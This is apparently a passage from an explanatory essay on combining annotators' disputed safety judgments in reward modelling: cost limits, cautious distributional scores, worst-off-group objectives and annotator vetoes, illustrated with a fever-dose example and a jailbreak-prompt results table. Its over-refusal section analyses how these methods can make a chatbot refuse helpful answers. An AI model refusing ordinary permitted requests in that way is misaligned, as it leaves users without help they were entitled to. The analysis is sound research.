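In the sampling example, suppose the unsafe answer has a cost of 1, the others have a cost of 0, and the limit is 0.01. If the unsafe answer ranks last, λ = 0.15 is enough to lower its share from 1.2% to 1%. If it ranks first, λ has to rise to about 5.2 to lower its share from 63.6% to 1%, and the second-ranked answer becomes the usual reply. Users see the unsafe answer in 1% of replies in both cases, so its place in the merged ranking, and therefore the choice of ranking distance, no longer decides how often it appears.

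This works less well when the same λ is used for many prompts. Suppose the unsafe answer ranks first for half the prompts and last for the other half. With λ at about 4.5, the unsafe answer's average share of replies stays at 1%, but its share is 2% in the first group and 0.01% in the second. For this reason, some later methods apply the limit to each prompt separately. Others build the safety labels into a DPO-like loss and do without the cost model.

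Developers still have to merge the safety labels. In the fever example, a majority of six to five would label A safe, so the limit on harm would not keep A from users.

### Penalizing disputed answers

Distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates a range of scores for each answer and does not need separate labels for harm. A cautious developer can rank the answers by a low point of that range instead of the average. Suppose a harmful answer has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe answer has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The harmful answer ranks first by average. But the score that each answer exceeds 99% of the time is −0.3 for the harmful answer and 0.3 for the safe one, so the cautious ranking puts the safe answer first.

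Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless comparisons. Annotators had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward models were trained without labels showing which criterion applied. The test used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a model into giving harmful help, and paired a safe answer with a harmful one for each prompt. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' helpfulness judgments on harmless prompts.

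| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score categories, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
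| Score categories, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious version preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model trained on the same data, and lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. The improvement comes from the cautious scoring, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when they used average scores. The experiment tested only the reward models' preferences, not the replies of a chatbot trained with those models.

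The method can also reveal that a data set mixes different criteria. With a normal distribution, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

In the fever example, the cautious score would penalize A because people disagree about it, but it would also penalize a joke that six people love and five find tasteless. The score provides no threshold because the model learns only from comparisons, so one answer still ranks first even if all five are harmful.

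### Protecting the worst-off group

Kim and colleagues also mention methods that maximize the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Suppose a group's satisfaction falls by one for each place an answer drops in its ranking. If the system always shows the fever answer A, the five objectors get their last choice. If it always shows B, they get their first choice and the other six get their second. B is therefore better for the worst-off group. Because group size does not count, B would still be better with only one objector among a hundred annotators.

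But a language model can vary its answers, and showing A in 20% of replies is better for the worst-off group than always showing B. If the model always showed B, the six who prefer A would be worst off, because they would get their second choice every time. With A in 20% of replies, each group gets an answer that it ranks 1.8 on average. A model trained this way would give one parent in five a dose that the objectors consider unsafe. If developers treated A as the objectors' hundredth choice instead of their fifth, its share would fall only to 1%.

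Kim and colleagues point out that these methods usually also require knowing who belongs to which group. Demographic labels are a poor substitute for people's views about harm, since raters' traits explained so little in the PluriHarms data. The five annotators who object to the dose all checked it, but they may have nothing else in common.

Other objectives focus on the worst replies instead of the worst-off people, for example by maximizing the average quality of the worst 1% of replies. If petrol is the worst answer, this measure is the same whether petrol appears in 1.2% or 3.2% of replies, because petrol makes up the entire worst 1% in both cases. The measure improves only when petrol appears in less than 1% of replies.

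### Over-refusal and vetoes

All these methods can make a model too cautious. The standard reward model trained only on harmlessness rarely preferred a harmful answer, but it did no better than chance at recognizing helpful ones. A chatbot trained on its scores could avoid harmful answers but be nearly useless, and in mental health, where a refusal can do harm, it might also be unsafe.

Giving every annotator a veto would be the simplest way to respect the objection to the fever answer, but annotators' mistakes would then cause harmless answers to be rejected. If each annotator wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers unsafe, independently of the others, a panel of eleven would reject about 10% of harmless answers, and a panel of 104, the number of raters left in DICES, would reject 65%.

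Requiring three objections from the panel of eleven would cut wrongful rejections to less than 0.02%, but it would miss real dangers that few people notice. If one person in five would recognize a danger, at least one of eleven annotators objects 91% of the time, while three or more object only 38% of the time. Larger panels can reduce both kinds of error. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models do not reliably stand in for raters from different cultures, but can help find the items those raters disagree on. Developers could use the models to decide which answers need a larger panel.

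A veto also lets a small group control the result, since a group that rejects every answer but one decides what everyone sees. Kim and colleagues propose a limit on this power. In its strictest form, a group of 10% of annotators can never get its favourite answer shown in more than 10% of replies, whatever rankings it reports. But the limit also applies to honest objections. If A and B were the only fever answers, the five objectors could get B shown in at most 45% of replies.

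Developers could instead set a threshold for each person on requests where the harm depends on the user's values. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a hundred of one rater's judgments and asked it to predict that person's other ratings. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when they gave it the group's average ratings. A personal threshold would not help with the fever answer, because the dose's effect on the child does not depend on the parent's values.

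Vetoes would be easier to check if annotators gave reasons for them. A pharmacist can verify an objection to a dose and set aside a complaint about wording. For an answer about suicide, developers might ask a psychiatrist, but the judgment could depend on which psychiatrist they chose.
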